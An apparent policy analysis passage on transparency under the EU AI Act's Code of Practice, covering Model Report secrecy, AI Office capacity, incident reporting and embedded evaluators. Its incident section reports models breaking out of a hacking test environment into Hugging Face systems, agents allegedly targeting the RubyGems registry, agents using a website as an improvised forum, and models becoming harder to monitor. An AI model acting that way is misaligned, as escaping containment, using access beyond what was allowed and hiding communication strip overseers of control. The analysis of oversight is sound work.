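The refusal example also gives a little support to the view that a say on the rules can replace scrutiny of individual models. A rule to count refusals as successes would work for every model, so the AI Office could put it in the Code and invite comments on it. But outsiders can propose that rule only because OpenAI published how it scored the tests. People often find out what a general rule should cover by looking closely at one model.

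### Whether the AI Office can do the checking

Because the AI Office receives every signatory's report, it has a better chance than any outside group of noticing when small increases in risk add up across companies. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can happen when companies compare their models with rivals', and that small increases can also go unnoticed when a provider compares each model with its last.

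The AI Office needs enough staff to read them properly. In a statement printed with the European Commission's safety chapter in July 2025, the Chairs supported expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 people. They praised its existing staff but wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and consider what they meant for the Office. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, from November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers still thought Europe had to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Neither statement shows that the Office has misjudged a model, but both are reasons not to assume that it has the capacity.

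Regulators make value judgements too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that stresses humanity's long-term wellbeing. He contrasted the movement's focus on catastrophes with an AI ethics tradition focused on human rights. Such links don't make an official's judgement bad. But if the Office has time to investigate only one problem in depth, it may have to choose between a possible weapons risk and a possible discrimination risk, and the Code doesn't determine which to choose.

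General guidance can reduce the judgement needed. The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 used ordinary legal methods, such as examining a measure's wording and purpose, to produce a checklist for providers. It found that the measure on allocating responsibilities, one of the more detailed in the chapter, most needed clarification. The Commission could ask for public comments on guidance like this, which would extend participation beyond the drafting of the rules.

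Guidance would not settle who checks the AI Office. If the Office accepts a weak justification, hardly anyone else outside the provider has the full report needed to notice. This matters more if the Office is too close to the companies. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see a risk of regulatory capture in how the Act and the Code divide responsibility between EU institutions and large companies.

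### What has to stay secret

Some parts of a Model Report are clearly sensitive. A provider has to describe its security measures, for example, and the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. Publishing the former could help thieves, and publishing the latter could help competitors. But these are reasons to withhold particular passages. A report could be divided roughly like this:

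| Material | Reason for secrecy | Who could reasonably see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons-related test tasks, ways around safeguards, security details | Could help attackers | AI Office and vetted reviewers |
| Training techniques and development plans | Could help competitors | AI Office, and others after a delay |
| Test scores and how the provider counted them | A high score could show attackers which model to use | Usually everyone, with some results rounded or delayed |
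| Limits, safety margins and rules for applying them | Usually weak | Everyone |
| Who tested the model, for how long and with what access | Usually weak | Everyone |

In the invented hacking example, the provider could publish its score, limit and margin without revealing a single task.

Under Measure 7.7 in the European Commission's text of the Code, a provider can give the AI Office its Model Report "through a publicly accessible link", so the Code doesn't treat the whole report as secret. The 30-business-day limit on delaying evaluators' findings has an exception for rare cases, such as findings that would materially increase the risk if published. The same test could apply to passages in a Model Report. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) encouraged signatories to consider disclosing the separate technical documentation "in whole or in part".

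Companies already publish some of this material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from cases in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. A developer with something to hide would presumably not get this benefit, so it is a weak reason to rely on voluntary publication.

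Redaction has two problems. Passages that are harmless on their own can be revealing when somebody combines them, and a provider may black out an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The AI Office could deal with most of the second problem by comparing the redacted version with the unredacted text, which it has, but that would take more of its staff's time.

### Whether there is time

A public comment period before release would be hard to fit into the Code's timetable, under which even the AI Office may have to wait for the full report. Providers could reasonably object that a delay of a month or two would postpone useful products and security fixes.

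But scrutiny can still be useful after release, because people go on using the model, the provider can add safeguards or withdraw it, and the provider will probably use the same methods in its next report. Scrutiny after release is least useful when the release can't be undone. Anyone can keep a copy of a model once its weights are published, so the case for outside scrutiny before release is strongest for the most capable open models.

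### Who would comment

The drafting of the Code reflects poorly on open comment periods. Civil society made up only 11% of participants and industry as a whole nearly half, according to the European Partnership for Democracy.

Public comment on individual models could favor providers even more than comment on the rules. Suppose ten providers each release three models a year, and one person needs two weeks to review each model's report properly. Reviewing all 30 reports would take 60 weeks, which is more than a year's work for a small group's only AI specialist. Providers would have far more staff to defend their own reports, and could also comment on their rivals' reports.

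Having many people matters less for finding mistakes, though. During the drafting, a small group had to persuade the Chairs to choose its view over other reasonable ones, but a researcher who finds that a provider added up its test results wrongly only has to show the error. One good review can be enough, and groups could divide the reports among themselves. The imbalance would probably return in full for questions such as how much risk to accept, which is a reason to settle those in the rules as far as possible.

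It also matters who runs the consultation. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies involve outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers and compliance. The sample came mostly from a paid survey platform and wasn't limited to developers of the most capable models. Still, a provider that chose its own commenters might well choose customers. The AI Office could instead run the process and pay small groups for their time.

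### Arrangements in between

A third position is that a say on the rules can replace part of the scrutiny, so outsiders need to see less of each model but still need to see something. Several proposals would give them this limited view.

Redacted reports would let anyone compare a provider's result with the limit that provider set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports openness about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, because they clarify how developers justify their decisions. Redacted reports would be weakest on biological and cyber risks, where the evidence is most sensitive.

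Publishing a fuller report later, perhaps after a year, would do less harm to competitive positions. It would be almost as useful as immediate publication for learning whether the rules work, but much less useful for protecting people from that particular model, which may have been replaced by then.

Vetted reviewers could read the sensitive passages. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that independent experts from academia and civil society receive key information and advise developers and governments. Advice alone wouldn't tell the public much, so the reviewers would also need a right to publish their conclusions, including critical ones. Somebody other than the provider would have to choose and pay them. The Code leaves room for this but doesn't require it. Its signatories recognise only that cooperation with civil society and academia may involve agreements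 to share information.

Providers could also make public commitments before training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies state what capabilities they expect, what risk thresholds they will apply and who will test the model, so that people can check at release whether they followed through. This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient threshold after seeing the test results. But a wrong forecast wouldn't prove bad faith, and competitors would learn something about the company's plans.

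At least one provider has supported a version of the middle position. Three days before the Commission published the Code, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed transparency requirements for the largest developers as an interim step while governments, companies and academics developed agreed safety standards and evaluation methods. This suggests that better rules could eventually reduce the need for disclosure. They could do so for questions of value, but people would still need to see results to know whether the rules were working.

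Combining vetted reviewers who have a right to publish with redacted reports would meet most of the objections on both sides, because it would protect secrets, avoid delaying releases, and give someone outside the AI Office a chance to find mistakes. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether it would be enough, because providers and the AI Office hold the documents.

### The factual questions

The disagreement turns largely on these questions:

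- If several qualified teams applied the same Framework to the same test results, how often would they make the same decision? Frequent agreement would support relying on the rules.
- How many of the value choices in Model Reports recur from model to model? The AI Office could turn recurring ones into general rules and consult the public on them.
- How much of a typical report would actually help an attacker or a competitor?
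- How often does the AI Office find serious mistakes in the reports, and do outside reviewers find ones that it missed?
- How often has criticism after release led a provider to add a safeguard, change a limit or withdraw a model?
- If the AI Office invited comments on individual models and paid small groups to take part, who would respond?

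## What outsiders have been able to see and influence since the Code took effect

By December 2026, the AI Act's duties had applied to providers for sixteen months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four. Outsiders had learned quite a lot about how the leading companies say they manage risk, but much less about what those companies told the AI Office. When something went wrong, outsiders usually heard about it from someone other than the regulator.

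### Two published frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published the clearest example of a Framework summary under the Code, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. This was almost ten months after the duties began and about two months before the Commission could enforce them. OpenAI describes the document as the "publicly available summary" of the Safety and Security Framework that it wrote for the Code. It also serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires.

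Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and presented it as a response to California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic says the document also serves "other regulatory requirements". These presumably include the Code, but a reader can't tell from that phrase whether the document is Anthropic's summary under Measure 10.2.

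| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | May 2026 | December 2025 |
| Stated purpose | California's law and the Code | California's law and "other regulatory requirements" |
| Risks covered | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four, with sabotage by AI included under loss of control |
| Separate voluntary policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
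| Public documents about models | System cards with major releases | System cards with each new model family, and Risk Reports every three to six months |

California's law probably explains part of this. The Chairs had dropped the Code's general commitment to publish Frameworks, but California's legislature made publication compulsory, which helped give European groups that lost the argument in Brussels access to the two frameworks.

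Both companies had published voluntary safety policies before either law applied, so neither law fully explains why they publish them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public documents with parts of the Code. It found frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents it used were older than the Code. Meta had issued its latest version four days after the Code came out, the same month it refused to sign. A public framework is therefore poor evidence that the Code made a company publish one.

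xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, under which a signatory assigns someone to assure the board that its risk processes are adequate. The Institute found no oversight body and no mention of internal or external audit in xAI's framework of August 2025. An outsider can spot that gap, but only the AI Office can tell whether xAI filled it in the unredacted Framework.

### What a reader can check in OpenAI's summary

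The summary gives fairly full definitions of several risk tiers. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021.

The baseline year excludes today's chatbots, so OpenAI can't argue that a new model adds little because last year's model already gave the same help. GovAI had complained in its study of biological risk that providers use different baselines. Readers of this summary at least know which one OpenAI uses and could ask other providers for theirs.

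Outsiders have a much harder time checking which tier a particular model has reached. OpenAI sets test score levels in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but its section on accepting risk doesn't give those levels or the size of the safety margins, which it calls "appropriate". The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

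In the invented hacking test, a provider had a limit of 30%, a margin of five points and a score of 22%. A reader of OpenAI's summary would know that such numbers exist but not what they are. According to the summary, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Both practices suggest that in a borderline case it would consider the top of the confidence interval, 26% in this example, but neither commits it to doing so.

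The summary also shows a possible mismatch with the Code. The Code asks for measurable tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. Most of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are exploratory too. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before release. That is plausible for an influence operation, for example, where much depends on who uses the model and how many accounts they run, but it is an argument against having to set a tier at all. People outside the AI Office can't see whether the full Framework contains a tier for manipulation or how the Office responded.

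Fundamental rights are largely missing from both companies' lists. Civil society groups and lawmakers had got them restored to the final text of the Code, so every signatory must at least consider them when it identifies systemic risks. Neither company's document adds a fifth risk to the mandatory four, though Anthropic studies discrimination and election integrity separately. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk centres on severe harm, and its only figures are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that gave job applicants with foreign names lower scores at thousands of employers would never cause a single incident on that scale.

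Both companies may have examined these risks and concluded that they were not systemic, as the Code allows. Their reasons would then be in documents that go to the AI Office. The groups that fought for the wording can see no effect from it on either list, and they cannot tell why.

### Looking for Model Report summaries

Summaries of Model Reports are harder to identify than summaries of Frameworks. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, lists the resources the company provides to customers and developers preparing for the Act. These include model documentation, system cards, safety information and usage policies, but nothing called a Model Report summary.

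The Code requires a summary only where necessary, and a system card could serve as one. A reader who finds no summary therefore can't tell whether the provider published the information under another name, decided a summary was unnecessary, or broke its commitment.

OpenAI also wrote in that post that the Code came out of "extensive multi-stakeholder processes". It reasonably cited this broad participation in support of the rules, and did not suggest that participation was a reason to disclose less to outsiders.

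Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the closest equivalent to the most important part of a Model Report, the reasons for going ahead. The company uses them to discuss threats and safeguards, give an overall level of risk, and explain its decision to continue developing and deploying its systems. Independent external parties can review them. But the reports cover Anthropic's systems together and come out every three to six months, so one may not coincide with the release of a particular model. Anthropic also publishes them under its own policy, which it could change without breaking the Code.

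System cards can at least help outsiders understand why a company limited its testing. The Future of Life Institute noted that, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had not comprehensively assessed the model's capabilities because the model did not meet the company's threshold of being "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues had found that external evaluators got about a week with this model. A reader of both sources has a likely explanation for the short test and can argue about whether the threshold was right.

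### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, thought the title made the requests sound simpler than they were. He described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

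Most of what the public knows about those questions comes from an interview that Commissioner Virkkunen gave to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models from theft, by people or by AI
- how much access they give external evaluators
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside
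- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Code leaves "appropriate" access for evaluators largely undefined, but the AI Office can now compare what different companies consider appropriate. If it published even an anonymous comparison, evaluators could use it when they negotiate their next contract.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. That is sensible if those companies had already answered the questions, but it also means that the companies in closest contact with the regulator may leave the fewest formal records, a concern similar to the complaint about provider workshops during the drafting.

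The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers had given only sketchy summaries or none.

Every provider must publish a training summary, so outsiders could see when one was missing. They can't tell whether a safety summary is missing, because providers have to publish those only "if and insofar as necessary".

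If a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission has to send a second before it can fine the company for failing to reply. It can also go on to evaluate a model or order specific measures.

By November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent safety incidents. According to press reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This time a Commission spokesperson confirmed the subjects of the questions and the press named the companies, so the public knew somewhat more than in August, though still only what the Commission had asked.

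The AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Several groups doubted that the office could check the information it received from providers. The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to be ready to use stronger measures than information requests, including fines and removal from the market.

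### Ways to complain

Since August, outsiders have also had formal ways to reach the AI Office. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes three:

- Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach within the AI Office's exclusive powers.
- Downstream providers can complain that a model's provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or security.
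- People who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

These three tools give outsiders a part in scrutinizing individual models that they did not have during the drafting. How useful the tools are depends on what the person knows. A member of the public could complain about a missing training summary, or ask why OpenAI's summary has no tiers for manipulation, but could hardly complain that a provider had miscounted its results in a Model Report the public had never seen. An employee could make that complaint, so the whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for mistakes in the reports.

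### What incident reports reveal

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking abilities broke out of the test environment and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026) concluded that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

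In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also had not reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

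This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI could not confirm this, and said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing to report. But OpenAI was the first to judge whether its own incident was serious, and few people would have known about the incident without the outside researchers.

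Fischer and Presta (2026) went further in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November, writing that companies now decide how, when and what to report. This overstates companies' discretion under EU law, which requires them to report serious incidents, but it is closer to what happens in practice, at least for incidents that nobody else notices.

Incident reports also go to the regulator, not to the public. Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, September 2026) found that people had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators, and businesses that rogue AI agents had broken into. Kara took this as a sign of important gaps in incident reporting, because several jurisdictions already required reports.

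In the Hugging Face case, the EU's rules compare fairly well with California's. Californian officials said the incident did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while the AI Office received a notification. But the EU requires no independent investigation of an incident, and developers don't routinely have to share what they learned with one another. Kara recommended independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. The brief also called for mandatory reports on near-misses and on incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would leave companies less room to decide what counts as a reportable incident.

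Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post", Gao reported. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but the notification may have come after the post, or Benifei may not have known about it. Nobody outside the Commission, including lawmakers, automatically sees incident reports.

These cases also give a little evidence that criticism after the fact can bring changes within days. About five days after the researchers published their account of RubyGems, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster. Outside scrutiny was one of several pressures behind this response. Current and former employees had been speaking out about safety, the Commission had warned companies to take reporting seriously, and the heads of several laboratories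 had just agreed to do more.

### The report that X wanted to keep

Somebody who wants to read a Model Report could ask the Commission for it under the EU's law on access to documents. Nobody seems to have publicly tested this, but a journalist tried something similar with the social media platform X.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large online platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, including harm to fundamental rights and to minors, and send the Commission a report. The journalist asked for X's first report, from 2023. The Commission refused without examining whether it could release parts of the report. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Commission cited X's commercial interests, an ongoing investigation into the platform, and an independent audit.

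The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2024. X later published the report with redactions. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still recommended that the Commission make its own assessment, give the journalist as much of the report as possible, including any redacted parts that weren't really sensitive, and explain each refusal. The Commission did not follow the recommendation. Anjinho closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

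The Commission normally has to examine a document before refusing access to it, but EU courts have allowed it to presume that certain categories of document are confidential. The legal dispute was over the Commission's use of such a presumption for X's report. Anjinho found this unreasonable because the DSA requires the company to publish most of the report on a set timetable, with redactions where necessary, however far the Commission has got with its own assessment.

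That argument carries over only partly to Model Reports:

| | Risk report under the DSA | Model Report under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes it | The platform | The provider |
| Who receives it | The Commission | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission |
| Publication | Required by law, with redactions | A summary, if necessary |
| Deadline for publication | Yes | No |
| Reason for secrecy | Only for information that is reasonably sensitive | Article 78 protects confidential information and trade secrets |

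Without a duty to publish, the Commission would have a better case for presuming secrecy. It could also argue that providers would write less candid reports if they expected outsiders to read them. That is probably its best argument, because the AI Office depends on what providers choose to explain.

A requester could still argue that the Commission should go through the report and black out what is sensitive. A report can contain a good deal that isn't confidential, such as the name of an evaluator that the provider has already mentioned in a system card, and the Code itself lets providers submit a report through a public link. The X case supports this approach but does not settle whether the Commission has to follow it here.

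Winning such a case might not help much. The Ombudsman's recommendations don't bind the Commission, which disregarded them here. The inquiry also took about 20 months. By then a provider may well have replaced the model, and the reader would learn something about how the rules had worked, but too late to protect people while the model was in use.

### Assessors inside the companies

The deepest outside access so far has come from private agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

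This is a large change from ordinary external testing. In July, Anthropic still described external evaluations as running through an API, where possible with settings that stop the company from storing what evaluators send and receive. Evaluators can find out what a model does through an API, but with an employee's access they may also find out how the company reached its decision, which is the part of a Model Report that outsiders most lack.

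OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The two companies' terms for redaction could work quite differently. A company with a right to "narrow" redactions has to defend each one as narrow, while "confidential" can cover most of what happens inside a company. The usefulness of a redacted report will depend largely on whether the assessors can tell readers what kind of information the company removed. A report with half a page missing is still useful if the assessor can write that the missing part doesn't affect the conclusion.

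Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority. A bank examiner works for a public body, and the bank can't end the arrangement because it disliked the last report. Neither the law nor the Code gives METR this protection. Two companies chose to make these agreements, and companies that didn't want them have no equivalent.

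Because METR is present in both companies, its staff can see whether the two apply similar limits to similar results, within whatever confidentiality rules they have accepted. But this also makes a lot of outside scrutiny depend on one non-profit. The new arrangements do little for the rights groups and rightsholders who took part in drafting the Code, because the assessors are technical organisations and their reports will probably be about technical risks. Those groups can still read the published reports and ask better questions, which they could not do a year earlier.

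### Who interprets the Code now

The Code is still changing in practice, because somebody has to decide what its vaguer words mean. Several bodies have a part in this or in the wider supervision of the Act:

| Body | Who takes part | Recent activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories and the AI Office | Discussed marginal-risk clauses and copyright in July 2026 |
| AI Board | Member States | Heard an update on technological developments on 18 November 2026 |
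| Advisory Forum | Commercial and non-commercial members | Elected two co-chairs and heard about enforcement on 16 November 2026 |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Its leaders discussed cooperation with the Board and the Forum |

The taskforce is the closest thing to a continuation of the provider workshops. In July it discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a provider take account of a competitor's unsafe release. The discussion was largely about how much risk the public should bear for the sake of competition. People without technical training could have a view on that, but the AI Office gave signatories its answer without holding a public consultation.

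The Advisory Forum gives civil society a more secure place than it had in the drafting. Uuk reports that members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as co-chair to represent non-commercial views, alongside Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata for commercial ones. The Center had led some of the objections to the Code's third draft. The AI Office now briefs the Forum on enforcement, incidents and the automation of AI research.

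But a briefing does not give access to the documents, and the Forum may turn to other subjects next. At the November meeting, its members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible areas of work, both of which are broader than the Safety and Security chapter.

Expert reports provide some of the interpretation of the Code. The analysis of Commitment 8 that the European Commission published in October 2026 divides a company's responsibilities for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and on general principles of EU law, including proportionality. Its checklist is meant for providers, but outsiders could also use it to look for the four responsibilities in xAI's public framework, for example, although the report does not give them a right to an answer.

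### An argument about energy

The clearest attempt by an outsider to correct the Code after publication came from a member of the European Parliament. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. The member noticed that the Code seems to exempt them from this in some circumstances, and asked the Commission to align the Code with the Act.

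The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and the lawmaker complained to the European Ombudsman. Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 19 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. In the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to answer the specific concerns and explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, as the lawmaker had suggested, and requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

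The question about general validity no longer matters much, because the 2026 amendment removed the power to grant it, but the other two still do. Providers had complained throughout the drafting that the Code went beyond the Act, whereas this lawmaker argued that it required less. If the lawmaker is right, a signatory could follow the Code on energy in good faith and still fall short of the Act, since adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This could happen even though the AI Office and the Board had found the Code adequate.

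The Commission's position has some logic. Independent experts wrote the Code after a long consultation, and companies signed that text. If officials could rewrite single measures on request, signatories would no longer know what they had agreed to, and the best-connected petitioners might get the most changes. But the Commission could examine a measure without rewriting it. It could tell signatories that following the Code isn't enough on that point, and leave the wording to the review due by summer 2027.
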